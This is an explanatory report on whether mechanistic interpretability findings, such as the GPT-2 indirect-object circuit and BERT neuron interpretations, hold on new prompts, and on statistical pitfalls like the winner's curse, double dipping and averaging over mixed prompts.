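# Whether interpretability findings hold on new prompts, and how to report the share that do

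## What an interpretability finding is and where the prompts come in

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. Much of the work concerns language models, which take a piece of text (the prompt) and predict how it continues. A researcher typically picks a behaviour, generates a set of prompts on which the model shows it, measures how much each internal part contributes on those prompts, and describes the parts that contribute most. The measurements come from one set of prompts, but the description is usually worded as a fact about the model. A part that matters on those prompts may matter less, or do something different, on prompts the researcher didn't test.

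### The parts of a model and the ways to test them

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. Each layer of the network adds to those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the list as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. The numbers in the network at any moment are its activations.

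Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's. The blocks between them transform the information within each position, and a neuron is one unit inside such a block. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to study, so researchers also look for features, which are directions in the activations that each stand for one concept. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild the model's activations by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature. A circuit is a subset of these parts, with the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out a task. "Component" here means any head, neuron, feature or connection that a claim can be about.

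To find out whether a component matters, researchers interfere with it. Ablation removes its activity, either by setting it to zero or by substituting its average over some reference prompts. Activation patching substitutes the activity that the same component had on a different prompt, for instance the same sentence with other names in it. In both cases the effect is a subtraction. For a component S, a prompt x and some score M of the model's output:

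effect of S on x = M(normal run on x) − M(run on x with S replaced)

Faithfulness applies the same idea to a whole circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and check how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task.

### The indirect object identification task

In the best-known worked example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. To produce many such sentences, they wrote 15 templates (sentences with gaps) and filled the gaps at random from a list of 100 English first names and hand-made lists of 20 common words for places and objects. They also used every template with the first two names swapped.

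Their metric was the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the right name minus its logit for the wrong one. A logit is the raw score the model gives to a possible next token. The logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of them.

Wang and colleagues then searched for components one head at a time. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names in place of the original ones. They then replaced one head's activity in the original run with its activity from the copy, letting the change reach the output only by routes that bypass all other heads. They call this path patching. For each head, they averaged the change in logit difference over more than 200 pairs of sentences. Only a few heads in the last layers stood out. Replacing the activity of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head,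 counting from zero) made the logit difference fall sharply, while replacing that of 10.7 and 11.10 made it rise.

The three helpful heads put most of their attention on the indirect object, so Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads copy whichever name they attend to. To check this, they computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they called the three "Name Mover Heads". Working backwards, they assembled a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, which they summarise as finding all the names in the sentence, discarding those that occur twice, and outputting the remaining one. The circuit on its own recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

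Besides being averaged over, the prompts supply the replacement activity, since the copies with three unrelated names come from the same templates. They also affect which heads make the list. Eight of the 26 are "backup" heads, which take over when the Name Movers are disabled. Wang and colleagues included them because their effect exceeded 2%, a cut-off they call arbitrary. The 87% is an average over sentences from the same generator, so it measures how well the circuit does on more of the kind of text used to find it.

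### A finding has a component, an effect and a scope

In this report, a finding is a claim with three parts: a named component, an effect or role, and a scope, which is the range of prompts over which the claim is supposed to hold. For example, one of the findings above, stated in full, is that in GPT-2 small, head 9.9 raises the logit difference by copying the indirect object to the output, on sentences from these 15 templates, in either name order, with first names that are single tokens. An effect is a measured quantity. A role, such as "name mover", is an interpretation of several measurements and usually goes beyond them.

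Barez and colleagues define a component's effect on a behaviour as the average of its effects over the prompts that represent the behaviour. Changing those prompts can change the average even if the model's weights stay the same. The average also hides variation among the prompts. A head with an effect of 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest gets the same score as a head with an effect of 1 on all of them, although the first head's role has a narrower scope. Barez and colleagues suggest also reporting coverage, the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds some minimum.

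Papers often don't state the scope of their claims. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe that the target of inference "often remains implicit" in questions such as "What does this head do?" They argue that an ablation experiment supports a statement about how the edit changes a score on the prompts evaluated. Their running example is refusal, where a model declines a harmful request. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, that establishes an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the effect will hold against new kinds of attack. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) note that researchers usually analyse circuits only in the prompt format they used to extract them, so there is no prior reason to expect the circuits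 to work in other formats.

Wang and colleagues document their prompts better than some others do, listing every template in an appendix. They also tested some of their heads well outside the task. On sequences of random tokens, for example, heads 4.11 and 2.2 attended to the preceding token more than any other heads did, as their assigned role predicts. The evidence for those two heads therefore covers a wider range of text than the evidence for most of the circuit. A reader who sees only the phrase "the indirect object identification circuit" cannot know this. Even a careful description of the prompts can miss a distinction that affects the circuit. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) notes that earlier work on the task did not distinguish sentences that begin "Mary and John" from those that begin "John and Mary", and reports subtle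 differences between the circuits for the two orders.

It is unclear how common this omission is. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) provides the closest thing to a count. It reports that none of ten hand-picked papers had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims. A second check of 30 papers had the same result, though the coders used only titles, abstracts and publication details. The audit covered causal assumptions, such as whether a circuit captures every relevant pathway, but not whether papers specified which prompts their claims were about.

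### Three kinds of new prompt

The discovery set is the set of prompts a researcher uses to choose a finding. Held-out prompts are those that played no part in choosing, tuning or wording the finding. They can differ from the discovery set by a little or a lot. The examples below assume a component found on a single template, which produces prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

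| Kind of new prompt | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw from the same template | The words in the gaps | When Anna and Paul went to the park, Paul gave a ring to |
| New wording or template, same task | The sentence around the names | Friends Mary and John found a drink at the store. John gave it to |
| New variant of the task | The structure of the problem | When Mary and John went to the store, Mary felt tired. John gave a drink to |

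Fresh draws are the mildest test, and they check whether the result depended on the particular sentences sampled. Nainani and colleagues generated 200 sentences by Wang and colleagues' method and found that the indirect object circuit kept 89.5% of the model's logit difference, close to the original 87%. A stricter version also holds out some words, so the new sentences contain names or verbs that never occurred in the discovery set.

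New wordings test whether a finding holds across the task or only for one way of phrasing it. The model itself may work differently when the wording changes. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) traced circuits in GPT-2 small for subject–verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match the subject) and found that the model relied on different circuits for different templates. The paper adds that a task has an effectively unlimited number of possible templates, so it may not be possible to find a complete circuit for it. If that is right, researchers have to state which templates a claim covers, or how to sample them, because naming the task alone doesn't define the claim's scope.

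A variant changes the problem as well as the phrasing. In the table's last example, both names occur twice, so the three-step procedure that Wang and colleagues describe would discard both and have nothing to output. Such a prompt tests the stated role because we can use the role to predict what will happen on it. Circuits often fail on variants. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants and found only 43 in which each variant's circuit remained faithful on the other's prompts.

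Grouping all of this together as "new data" would lose information, because different changes to a prompt can affect a finding by different amounts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studied language models that grade text, and first traced circuits on two halves of the same data. The overlap between the circuits, measured as the connections found in both as a share of those found in either, was between 65% and 80%. Rewording the instruction changed the circuits about as much as this resampling did. Renaming the labels of the fields in the prompt, which looks like a smaller edit, lowered the overlap by a further 10 to 25 percentage points. How large an edit looks to a human reader is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the model, and a comparison with a fresh draw of the same data is needed to tell how much of any difference is sampling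 noise.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) covers most of this range with a single circuit, for subject–verb agreement. It reports that the circuit generalised to held-out subjects and to held-out verbs, and that activations from one template could control agreement in others, though activations from the simplest template did not transfer well to the rest. The authors also altered their main template in six ways. The circuit scored between 81% and 88% on their measure of sufficiency for most of the altered versions, against 83% for the original, but it did not carry over when they inserted an adverb just before the verb. Reporting only that the circuit "generalises" would leave out both exceptions.

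The borders between the three kinds of new prompt are partly a matter of judgement. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) treats the order of the two names as a "high-level template" and the 15 wordings as "low-level" ones, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts a change of name order as a change to the structure of the task. The kind also depends on which prompts were used for discovery. If a component was found on one template, prompts from the other 14 are new wordings. Wang and colleagues pooled all 15 templates, so for their findings, new prompts from those same 14 are fresh draws. Any report of a retention rate, the share of findings that survive a held-out test, therefore needs to state which prompts were new and in what way.

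### New prompts are a different question from new models

Researchers also use "generalise" for findings that carry over from one model to another. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what we can infer about one instance from a discovery in another. Testing a finding on new prompts in the same model means repeating the measurement on the same component, such as head 9.9. A second model may have no counterpart to that head. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect even two training runs of the same design on the same data to put the same function in the same position. Before testing a finding in a second model, a researcher must decide what would count as the same component: a head with the same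 function, one at a similar depth, one that appears at the same stage of training, or one with the same connections to other parts.

The answer can depend on that choice. Trott looked at heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, in nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models. In all the runs, the heads appeared at a very similar point in training, after roughly 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied considerably more. He ran every model on sentences from the same ten stories, so only the model varied. Wang and colleagues also took a preliminary look at a larger model, GPT-2 medium. It too had a small set of heads that directly influenced the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

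## How selecting findings on one prompt set inflates them

Findings can shrink or disappear even on new prompts from the same template, because researchers measure many components on one set of prompts and keep those with the largest effects. Some of those effects are large partly by luck, which doesn't carry over to the next set of prompts.

### Why the largest observed effects are too large

Call a component's average effect over every prompt that a template can produce its true effect. A researcher can run the model on only some of those prompts, and so measures

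observed effect = true effect + sampling error

The sampling error depends on which prompts are in the set. If the prompts are independent draws, the error averages zero over many repetitions of the experiment. Its typical size, the standard error, is the standard deviation of the effect across prompts divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

When a researcher picks components because their observed effects are large, those effects tend to be overestimates, which statisticians call the winner's curse. A component can make the list because its true effect is large, because its error happened to be large, or both. Components whose errors lowered their observed effects tend to miss the list, so the errors of the listed components average more than zero. When someone measures the same components on new prompts, the effects therefore tend to fall. If a researcher instead names a component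 in advance, its observed effect is about as likely to be too low as too high.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives its size for systems that propose several changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. On a fresh set of test cases, the measured effect of the best of K candidates exceeds its true effect by an average of

(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured effects, κ is how many standard deviations the best of K candidates typically lies above the average, and h² is the share of that lead that is real. The bias grows with the number of candidates, which raises κ, and with measurement noise, which lowers h².

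A single candidate is enough to produce the winner's curse. In the same paper's example, a harmful change has a true effect of −e, measured with noise of standard deviation e. The system accepts the change only if its measured effect is above zero. The measurement error averages zero overall but about 1.53e across accepted measurements, which makes the harmful change look mildly helpful. A researcher who tests one attention head and writes it up only if the effect clears a threshold faces much the same problem.

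### A worked example with 1,000 components

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher ablates 1,000 components one at a time and measures each effect on the same 40 independent prompts. Twenty of the components have a true effect of 0.5, in units of the per-prompt standard deviation, and the other 980 have no effect. The standard error of each component's mean effect is 1/√40, or about 0.16.

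Suppose the researcher applies a two-sided test at the 5% level to each component, selecting any whose observed effect is further than 0.31 from zero. The test finds about 18 of the 20 real components, but it also selects about 49 (5%) of the 980 inert ones. This is the problem of multiple comparisons, where an error rate that is tolerable for one test produces many errors over a thousand tests. The largest observed effect among the inert components will typically be about 0.54, which is more than the true effect of any real component.

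The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, also standard, is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the selected components to 5%.

| Selection rule | Observed effect needed | Components selected | Real ones among them | Average observed effect | Average true effect |
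|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test on each component | 0.31 | about 67 | about 18 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | about 0.56 | about 7 | nearly all | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Bonferroni | 0.64 | about 4 | nearly all | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The last column shows the average effect the researcher should expect on new prompts. The uncorrected list overstates its effects about threefold, mostly because of false alarms. The Bonferroni list contains almost no false alarms but still overstates its effects by nearly half. Its cut-off of 0.64 is above the true effect of 0.5, so a real component can pass only if sampling error adds at least 0.14 to its measured effect. A stricter cut-off would require a larger error. The Bonferroni rule also misses about 16 of the 20 real components.

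More prompts would reduce the overestimate. With 160 prompts instead of 40, the Bonferroni rule would select nearly all 20 real components, and their observed effects would average almost exactly 0.5. The uncorrected test would still select about 49 inert components, although their observed effects would be half as large as with 40 prompts.

In the indirect object circuit, selection probably added little to the measured effects of the three Name Mover Heads, because those effects, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences, were far from those of most other heads. The backup heads that only just cleared the 2% cut-off are more likely to have been included partly because of which prompts were sampled.

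### Double dipping

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, because brain scans also measure many locations at once and papers describe only a few of them. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, defined double dipping as using the same data to select what to analyse and then to analyse it, when the result isn't independent of the selection. They read all 134 functional MRI studies that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them (42%). Another 20 gave too little information to judge. They did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong, because they couldn't tell how severe the distortions were, and a paper's main claim may not rest on the distorted result.

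To find out how much selection can distort results, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the data, they selected the brain locations whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then split the data, trained a classifier on one half and tested whether it could identify the task from the other half. It was right more than 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Random numbers put through the same procedure gave equivalent results. Once they corrected the selection step, accuracy at identifying the task fell to chance for both the random numbers and the real scans. The classifier could still identify the object's category from the real scans about 75% of the time, so part of the original result was real.

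The researchers in this demonstration kept separate training and test data, but they split the data after choosing the locations. An interpretability researcher would make the same mistake by using all the prompts to choose attention heads, then training a classifier on half of the prompts and testing it on the other half.

A second demonstration shows that correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't prevent the distortion. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by looking for places where the response to A exceeded the response to D, corrected properly for the number of places, and then used the same data to compare A with B. The measured response to A was significantly higher in 20 of 100 simulations, when only 5 were expected by chance, because the selection favoured locations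 where noise raised the response to A. A circuit study would make the same mistake if it chose heads by their effect on sentences that begin "Mary and John", and then used the same sentences to show that the heads matter more for that order of names than for the reverse.

Double dipping can also involve the choice of prompts. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (2019) describes researchers who see no overall change in a group of neurons, sort the neurons by their activity before the treatment, and then find that activity rose in those that started low. Some of these neurons were low only by chance and would have risen anyway. The same flaw occurs when researchers sort prompts into two groups by how strongly a feature responded, then use the same responses to show that the feature behaves differently in the two groups.

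*What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which tests claims about whether models explain their own behaviour accurately, warns that choosing a layer by the size of an intervention's effect there biases the later test of whether the effect is specific. It recommends that researchers fix the rule for choosing a layer before they look at any intervention results. This is hard to do throughout a project. The paper's main analysis uses a single kind of misleading cue, an appeal to authority, which was chosen because it had the strongest and cleanest effect during development, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

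Multiple comparisons, the winner's curse and double dipping are distinct problems that often occur together. Multiple comparisons add false positives to the list of selected findings. The winner's curse makes the effects on that list look too large, including the real ones. Double dipping means reporting results from the same data used to select the findings, so the published numbers contain both errors.

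Researchers disagree about how much the overestimates matter. *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010) presents five researchers' separate answers to the same questions. Martin Lindquist thought it acceptable to report effect sizes for regions that had passed a corrected test, provided the aim was only to show that an effect existed and the paper explained how to read the numbers. Edward Vul thought such estimates meaningless because readers can't know how inflated they are. He added that most brain regions probably have some non-zero effect on most tasks, so merely detecting one is not very informative. All five agreed that estimates taken from the data used for selection are not useful measures of effect size.

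Vul's point probably applies to language models too, since few components are likely to have an effect of exactly zero. In practice, a "false alarm" will often be a component with an effect too small to matter, so the size of an effect is more informative than whether it passed a test. Lindquist notes that researchers use inflated effect sizes to decide how much data to collect in the next experiment, and so collect too little. In the invented example, a researcher who planned a follow-up around an effect of 0.73 would use fewer than half the prompts needed to detect the true effect of 0.5 with the planned reliability.

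### A split-half test of reasoning steps

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how many selected effects survive when only the sampling error changes, in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*. They studied the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers, so their results don't cover the model's internals.

In one study, researchers defined the importance of a reasoning step as the change it makes to the probability that the model reaches a given answer. To estimate that probability, they cut the text off just before the step, let the model finish it 50 times and counted how often it reached the answer. They did the same just after the step and took the difference. A response can contain hundreds of steps, so running a standard significance test on each difference to find the important ones creates a serious multiple comparisons problem.

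To check the flagged steps, Du and colleagues randomly split the 50 continuations at each point into two halves. They ran the test on one half, then re-tested the flagged steps on the other half. Across three sizes of the Qwen3 model, one of them also run in its longer "thinking" mode, only 10–36% of the flagged steps passed again. The effect had the same direction in both halves in 51–69% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The effects shrank to between 0.15 and 0.59 of their original size. The thinking mode, which produced the longest responses and therefore the most tests, had the lowest replication rates and the greatest shrinkage.

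The replication figure probably somewhat understates how many of the flagged steps had real effects. In the least favourable case, comparing 50 continuations with 50 others gives an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 28 percentage points. With 25 in each group, the change must be about 40 points for the same chance of detection, so the tests on the second half will have missed some real effects. The figures for direction and shrinkage are more informative because neither requires the second result to be significant.

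Correcting for the number of steps made real effects hard to detect. In simulations where one step changed the probability by 20 points, a per-step test with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction found that step less than 5% of the time. Du and colleagues got better results with their preferred method, which looks for places where the probability shifts to a new level and stays there, and pools all the continuations on either side of the shift. A stretch of 25 steps then supplies 1,250 continuations, compared with 50 from a single step. The method also requires strong evidence that the change exceeds 10 points. Of the steps it selected on one half of the data, 97–99% passed on the other half, where the effects were 0.93 to 0.98 times as large. Selection therefore inflates findings only slightly when the measurements are precise and the selected effects are large.

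Both halves of this experiment contain continuations of the same text, so it measures only selection error, not what would happen on new prompts. Its percentages also don't measure what share of heads or features would replicate. *Judge Circuits* found 65–80% overlap between the circuits from two halves of its data, which offers a rough comparison for model internals, although circuit overlap doesn't measure whether individual effects replicate.

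### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, which means choosing components on some of the prompts and measuring them on the rest. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026), a review of the statistical methods, points out that ordinary tests and confidence intervals remain valid on the remaining prompts however the researcher made the choice, even through informal exploration that nobody recorded. Sample splitting also suits interpretability experiments because researchers can measure every component on every prompt, which gives them data on each candidate in both sets.

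Splitting the prompts leaves fewer for selection and fewer for measurement. In the invented example, if the researcher kept back 20 of the 40 prompts, the 5% test would find about 12 of the 20 real components instead of 18, and the Bonferroni rule would on average find fewer than one. Thomas Nichols, one of the five researchers who debated circular analysis, objected that life is too short and budgets too limited for double experiments. That objection is strong when each experiment means scanning more people. It is weaker when prompts are made from templates, because a researcher can use all 40 for selection and generate another 40 with only some extra computing time. It is somewhat stronger again when the prompts come from a fixed dataset or need careful writing by hand.

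Researchers who can't get new data can use inference conditional on selection, which corrects the original estimate for the way they chose it. Suppose they selected a component because its observed effect exceeded a cut-off. Over repeated experiments, the observed effects that lead to selection all come from the part of the bell curve above that cut-off. Researchers therefore use this truncated curve, instead of the whole one, to find which true effects would make the observed value unsurprising.

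In the invented example, a component with an observed effect of 0.73 passes the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.64. Its ordinary 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 1.04, but the interval conditional on selection runs from roughly −0.3 to 1.0, which includes zero. For a component with an observed effect of 1.0, well above the cut-off, the two intervals are almost the same, at 0.69 to 1.31 and 0.65 to 1.31. Neufeld and colleagues list it as a drawback of the method that intervals become extremely wide for anything only just selected, and that their average width can be infinite.

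The method also requires an exact description of the selection rule, such as a fixed threshold on ablation effects, and each new rule needs its own derivation. It would not work for a circuit that a researcher assembled over weeks by looking at attention patterns and following up on hunches, because that process has no exact description.

Widening the intervals to allow for the number of candidates is easier, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. Neufeld and colleagues simulated picking a winner from several candidates, only one of which had a real effect, and applied a Bonferroni correction to 90% intervals. The corrected interval contained the winner's true effect 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won.

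Data carving is one compromise between these methods. It selects on part of the data, then uses all of it for the estimate, with a correction for the selection. It is more powerful than sample splitting, but ready-made software is scarce. Another option is shrinkage, which pulls every estimate towards the average. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on designing experiments with many treatments, describes it as a partial correction. How well it works depends on what the researcher assumes about the true effects. In the invented example, true differences account for only about 16% of the variation in observed effects, so shrinking every estimate by the same proportion would reduce 0.73 to about 0.13, far below the true value of 0.5.

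For most work on templates, then, a fresh set of prompts is the better choice, but it supports only claims about prompts of the same kind. The five researchers who debated circular analysis similarly held that new scans of the same people are enough for a claim about those people, but that a claim about people in general requires new people. Fresh sentences from the original templates can correct an inflated effect, but they can't show whether the effect depends on the wording those templates share.

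## Real effects that hold only for the prompts they were found on

A finding can fail on new prompts even without selection error. The component may have the stated effect on the discovery set while the model handles other prompts differently.

### A neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) described an early case in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is an older language model whose final layer produces 768 numbers for each sentence. The researchers treated each number as a neuron and tried to interpret it by reading the sentences that activated it most.

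For neuron 221, the top sentences from a set of Quora questions asked about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and reported an event, and those from a collection of novels described a character taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these datasets would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have depended on the dataset.

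Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets from neurons, compared with 4 of the 29 random sets. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns. Random directions in BERT's activations produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern among the top sentences for a direction is weak evidence that the model uses that direction for a concept.

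Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different part of the space for each dataset. Neighbouring sentences tend to resemble each other, so ten sentences from the same part look like examples of one concept. Annotators also contributed, since some saw patterns far more readily than others.

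Some meanings did hold across datasets. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation, and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. In a single dataset, they found such a trend for 23–30% of the pairs of neuron and word, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. They found a trend in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, which is also far more than chance would give. About 7% of the trends in any one dataset therefore appeared in all of them. That figure is probably too low, because some words occurred only about 100 times in a dataset, or about 20 times per group, and with so few occurrences noise could easily hide a real trend.

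### Circuits scored on other versions of the same task

The BERT study concerns what a neuron responds to, and not what happens when someone removes it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests causal claims, by finding a circuit on one variant of a task and scoring it on another. The researchers used GPT-2 small and two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built 32 variants of four tasks:

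- indirect object identification, for example with "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of first names
- entity binding, where the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must recall what one of the boxes contains
- addition, in symbols or in words
- completing a repeated sequence of names.

For each variant, they estimated how much every connection in the model contributed to the answer, averaged the estimates over 600 prompts, and kept the top 5% of connections as the circuit. They then scored each circuit on 200 held-out prompts from its own variant and from comparable ones:

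faithfulness = (circuit's score − empty circuit's score) / (full model's score − empty circuit's score)

The scores are logit differences between the right answer and a wrong one. Faithfulness can exceed 100% if the circuit's logit difference is larger than the full model's.

A circuit counted as failing to transfer if it scored lower on the other variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than a noise floor. The researchers set this floor by resampling the test prompts many times and measuring how far apart two scores for the same circuit could be. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points.

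Both circuits transferred in 43 of the 136 pairs of variants (32%), only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Both transferred in all 9 sequence-completion pairs and 3 of the 5 addition pairs, but in only 28 of the 101 entity-binding pairs and 3 of the 21 indirect-object pairs. The overall totals therefore depend heavily on which tasks the researchers included, and they mostly reflect entity binding because it accounts for most of the pairs.

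The table lists the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred. Each cell shows the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit, then the faithfulness of the circuit found on the other variant.

| Model | Variants compared | On the first variant | On the second variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Names / letters | 73% → 60% | 83% → 56% |
| Llama | Names / letters | 90% → 79% | 92% → 78% |
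| Qwen | Names / letters | 93% → 66% | 84% → 76% |
| Llama | Three people / extra sentence | 98% → 73% | 98% → 91% |
| Llama | First box / eighth box | 97% → 79% | 91% → 52% |
| Qwen | Third box / eighth box | 108% → 96% | 93% → 39% |
| Qwen | Fourth box / eighth box | 98% → 92% | 93% → 63% |

Replacing names with letters gave the most consistent result, breaking the transfer in both directions in all three models. In the last three rows, the variants differ only in which of the eight listed boxes the question is about. The circuit that Qwen uses for the third box recovers only 39% of the model's behaviour on the eighth, though a person would hardly regard these as different tasks.

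Some of the failures are much less convincing. Qwen's circuit for the eighth box recovered 96% of the model's behaviour on the third box, and counts as a failure only because the third box's own circuit scored 108%. Two of the five pairs count as one-way transfers because the noise floors were so low, even though no circuit fell short by more than about 3 points on another variant. A variant's own circuit is also not always the best for it. On questions about the first box, Qwen's circuit for the eighth box scored 122%, while the first box's own circuit scored 80%.

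The noise floor also measures only how a score changes with the test prompts. It leaves out how the circuit would change if the researchers found it again on fresh prompts of the same variant. The paper reports that circuits from two halves of one variant's data shared 58% of the connections found in either. The median overlap was 54% for pairs that transferred in both directions and 45% for the seven pairs in the table. Drops such as 93% to 39% are too large for this variation to explain, but it might explain several of the smaller drops, which are only a point or two above the floor.

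### Circuits traced one prompt at a time

Comparing variants only reveals differences the researchers thought to build into them. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, instead traced a separate circuit for each prompt, then checked which prompts had similar circuits. They wrote 3,000 indirect-object prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and kept those the model answered correctly.

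Their method starts from the parts of the model that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it searches for a small set of signals from earlier parts that made the head attend where it did. Removing those signals must reduce that attention below a threshold. The method then repeats the search for the heads that sent the signals, and so on back through the model, without ever averaging over prompts.

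The circuits grouped differently in each model. In GPT-2 small they split cleanly by name order. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped by wording and hardly at all by name order. In Gemma-2 2B they grouped only weakly by either, and the circuits for two prompts from the same template differed almost as much as those for two prompts picked at random. The variation in the two smaller models is probably real, because tracing errors could make circuits differ from prompt to prompt but would be unlikely to sort them by template.

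How different the circuits look depends on how much detail the description includes. The groups were most distinct when Franco and colleagues recorded which signal passed along each connection, and less distinct when they compared only the heads or only the connections. A claim that a certain head matters may therefore hold for more prompts than a claim about what passes through it, and different circuits can still share one mechanism.

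### What an average over mixed prompts describes

Most circuit studies average over prompts before choosing components. If the model handles those prompts in more than one way, the resulting circuit may not describe how it handles any of them. In the invented example below, three heads contribute to the answer on two templates, and their effects are additive.

| Head | Effect on template A | Effect on template B | Average, equal mix | Average, 80% template A |
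|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Q | 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The model relies on heads P and R for template A, and on heads Q and R for template B. A researcher who averages over an equal mix of the two templates and keeps the two largest effects will report a circuit of P and Q. The model does not use that pair on any prompt, and the circuit omits R, the only head that matters on both templates.

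Faithfulness doesn't reveal the mistake. The effects add up to 2.9 on each template, and P and Q together supply 2.0 of that on either one, so the circuit recovers 69% of the behaviour on both. It would also recover 69% on a held-out set drawn from the same mix. If 80% of the prompts came from template A, the researcher would report P and R instead, even though the model was the same. A head that helped on one template and did equal harm on the other would average zero and not be reported. To detect these problems, the researcher has to look at each head's effect on each template separately, which requires no extra runs of the model.

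*Data-driven Circuit Discovery* produced much the same outcome in a real model by deliberately mixing two tasks. In Llama, a circuit found on addition recovered 92% of the behaviour on addition and −17% on entity binding, which is worse than an empty circuit. The entity-binding circuit recovered 60% on its own task and 12% on addition. A circuit of the same size found on an equal mix of the two tasks recovered 92% on addition and 70% on entity binding. Of its connections, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's two high scores could easily conclude that the model has one mechanism for both tasks. Not every mixed circuit scored well on both tasks. With a cruder method of estimating contributions, the mixed circuit for these two tasks recovered 71% on addition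 and only 8% on entity binding.

The paper's results for GPT-2 small include an example within a single task. A circuit found on indirect-object prompts with both name orders recovered 73% of the behaviour on mixed test prompts. Scored separately, it recovered 76% where the giver's name came first and 40% where the recipient's did. A slower method, which ablates each connection directly, gave 94% on the mixed prompts, 95% with the giver first and 57% with the recipient first. In both cases the overall score is close to the higher of the two, so a reader who saw only that score couldn't tell that the other was much lower. Wang and colleagues' 87% is also an average over both name orders, but it comes from a different circuit, assembled by hand, and may not hide a similar gap.

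### Sorting the prompts first

As a remedy, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* proposes sorting the prompts into groups before averaging, then finding one circuit per group. For each prompt, the method lists the connections that account for 99% of the total estimated contribution. It compresses each list to 20 numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm groups prompts with similar numbers. The algorithm isn't given the task or variant that each prompt belongs to.

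In all three models, the method put prompts from only one task in each group, and each group's circuits were faithful mainly on that task.

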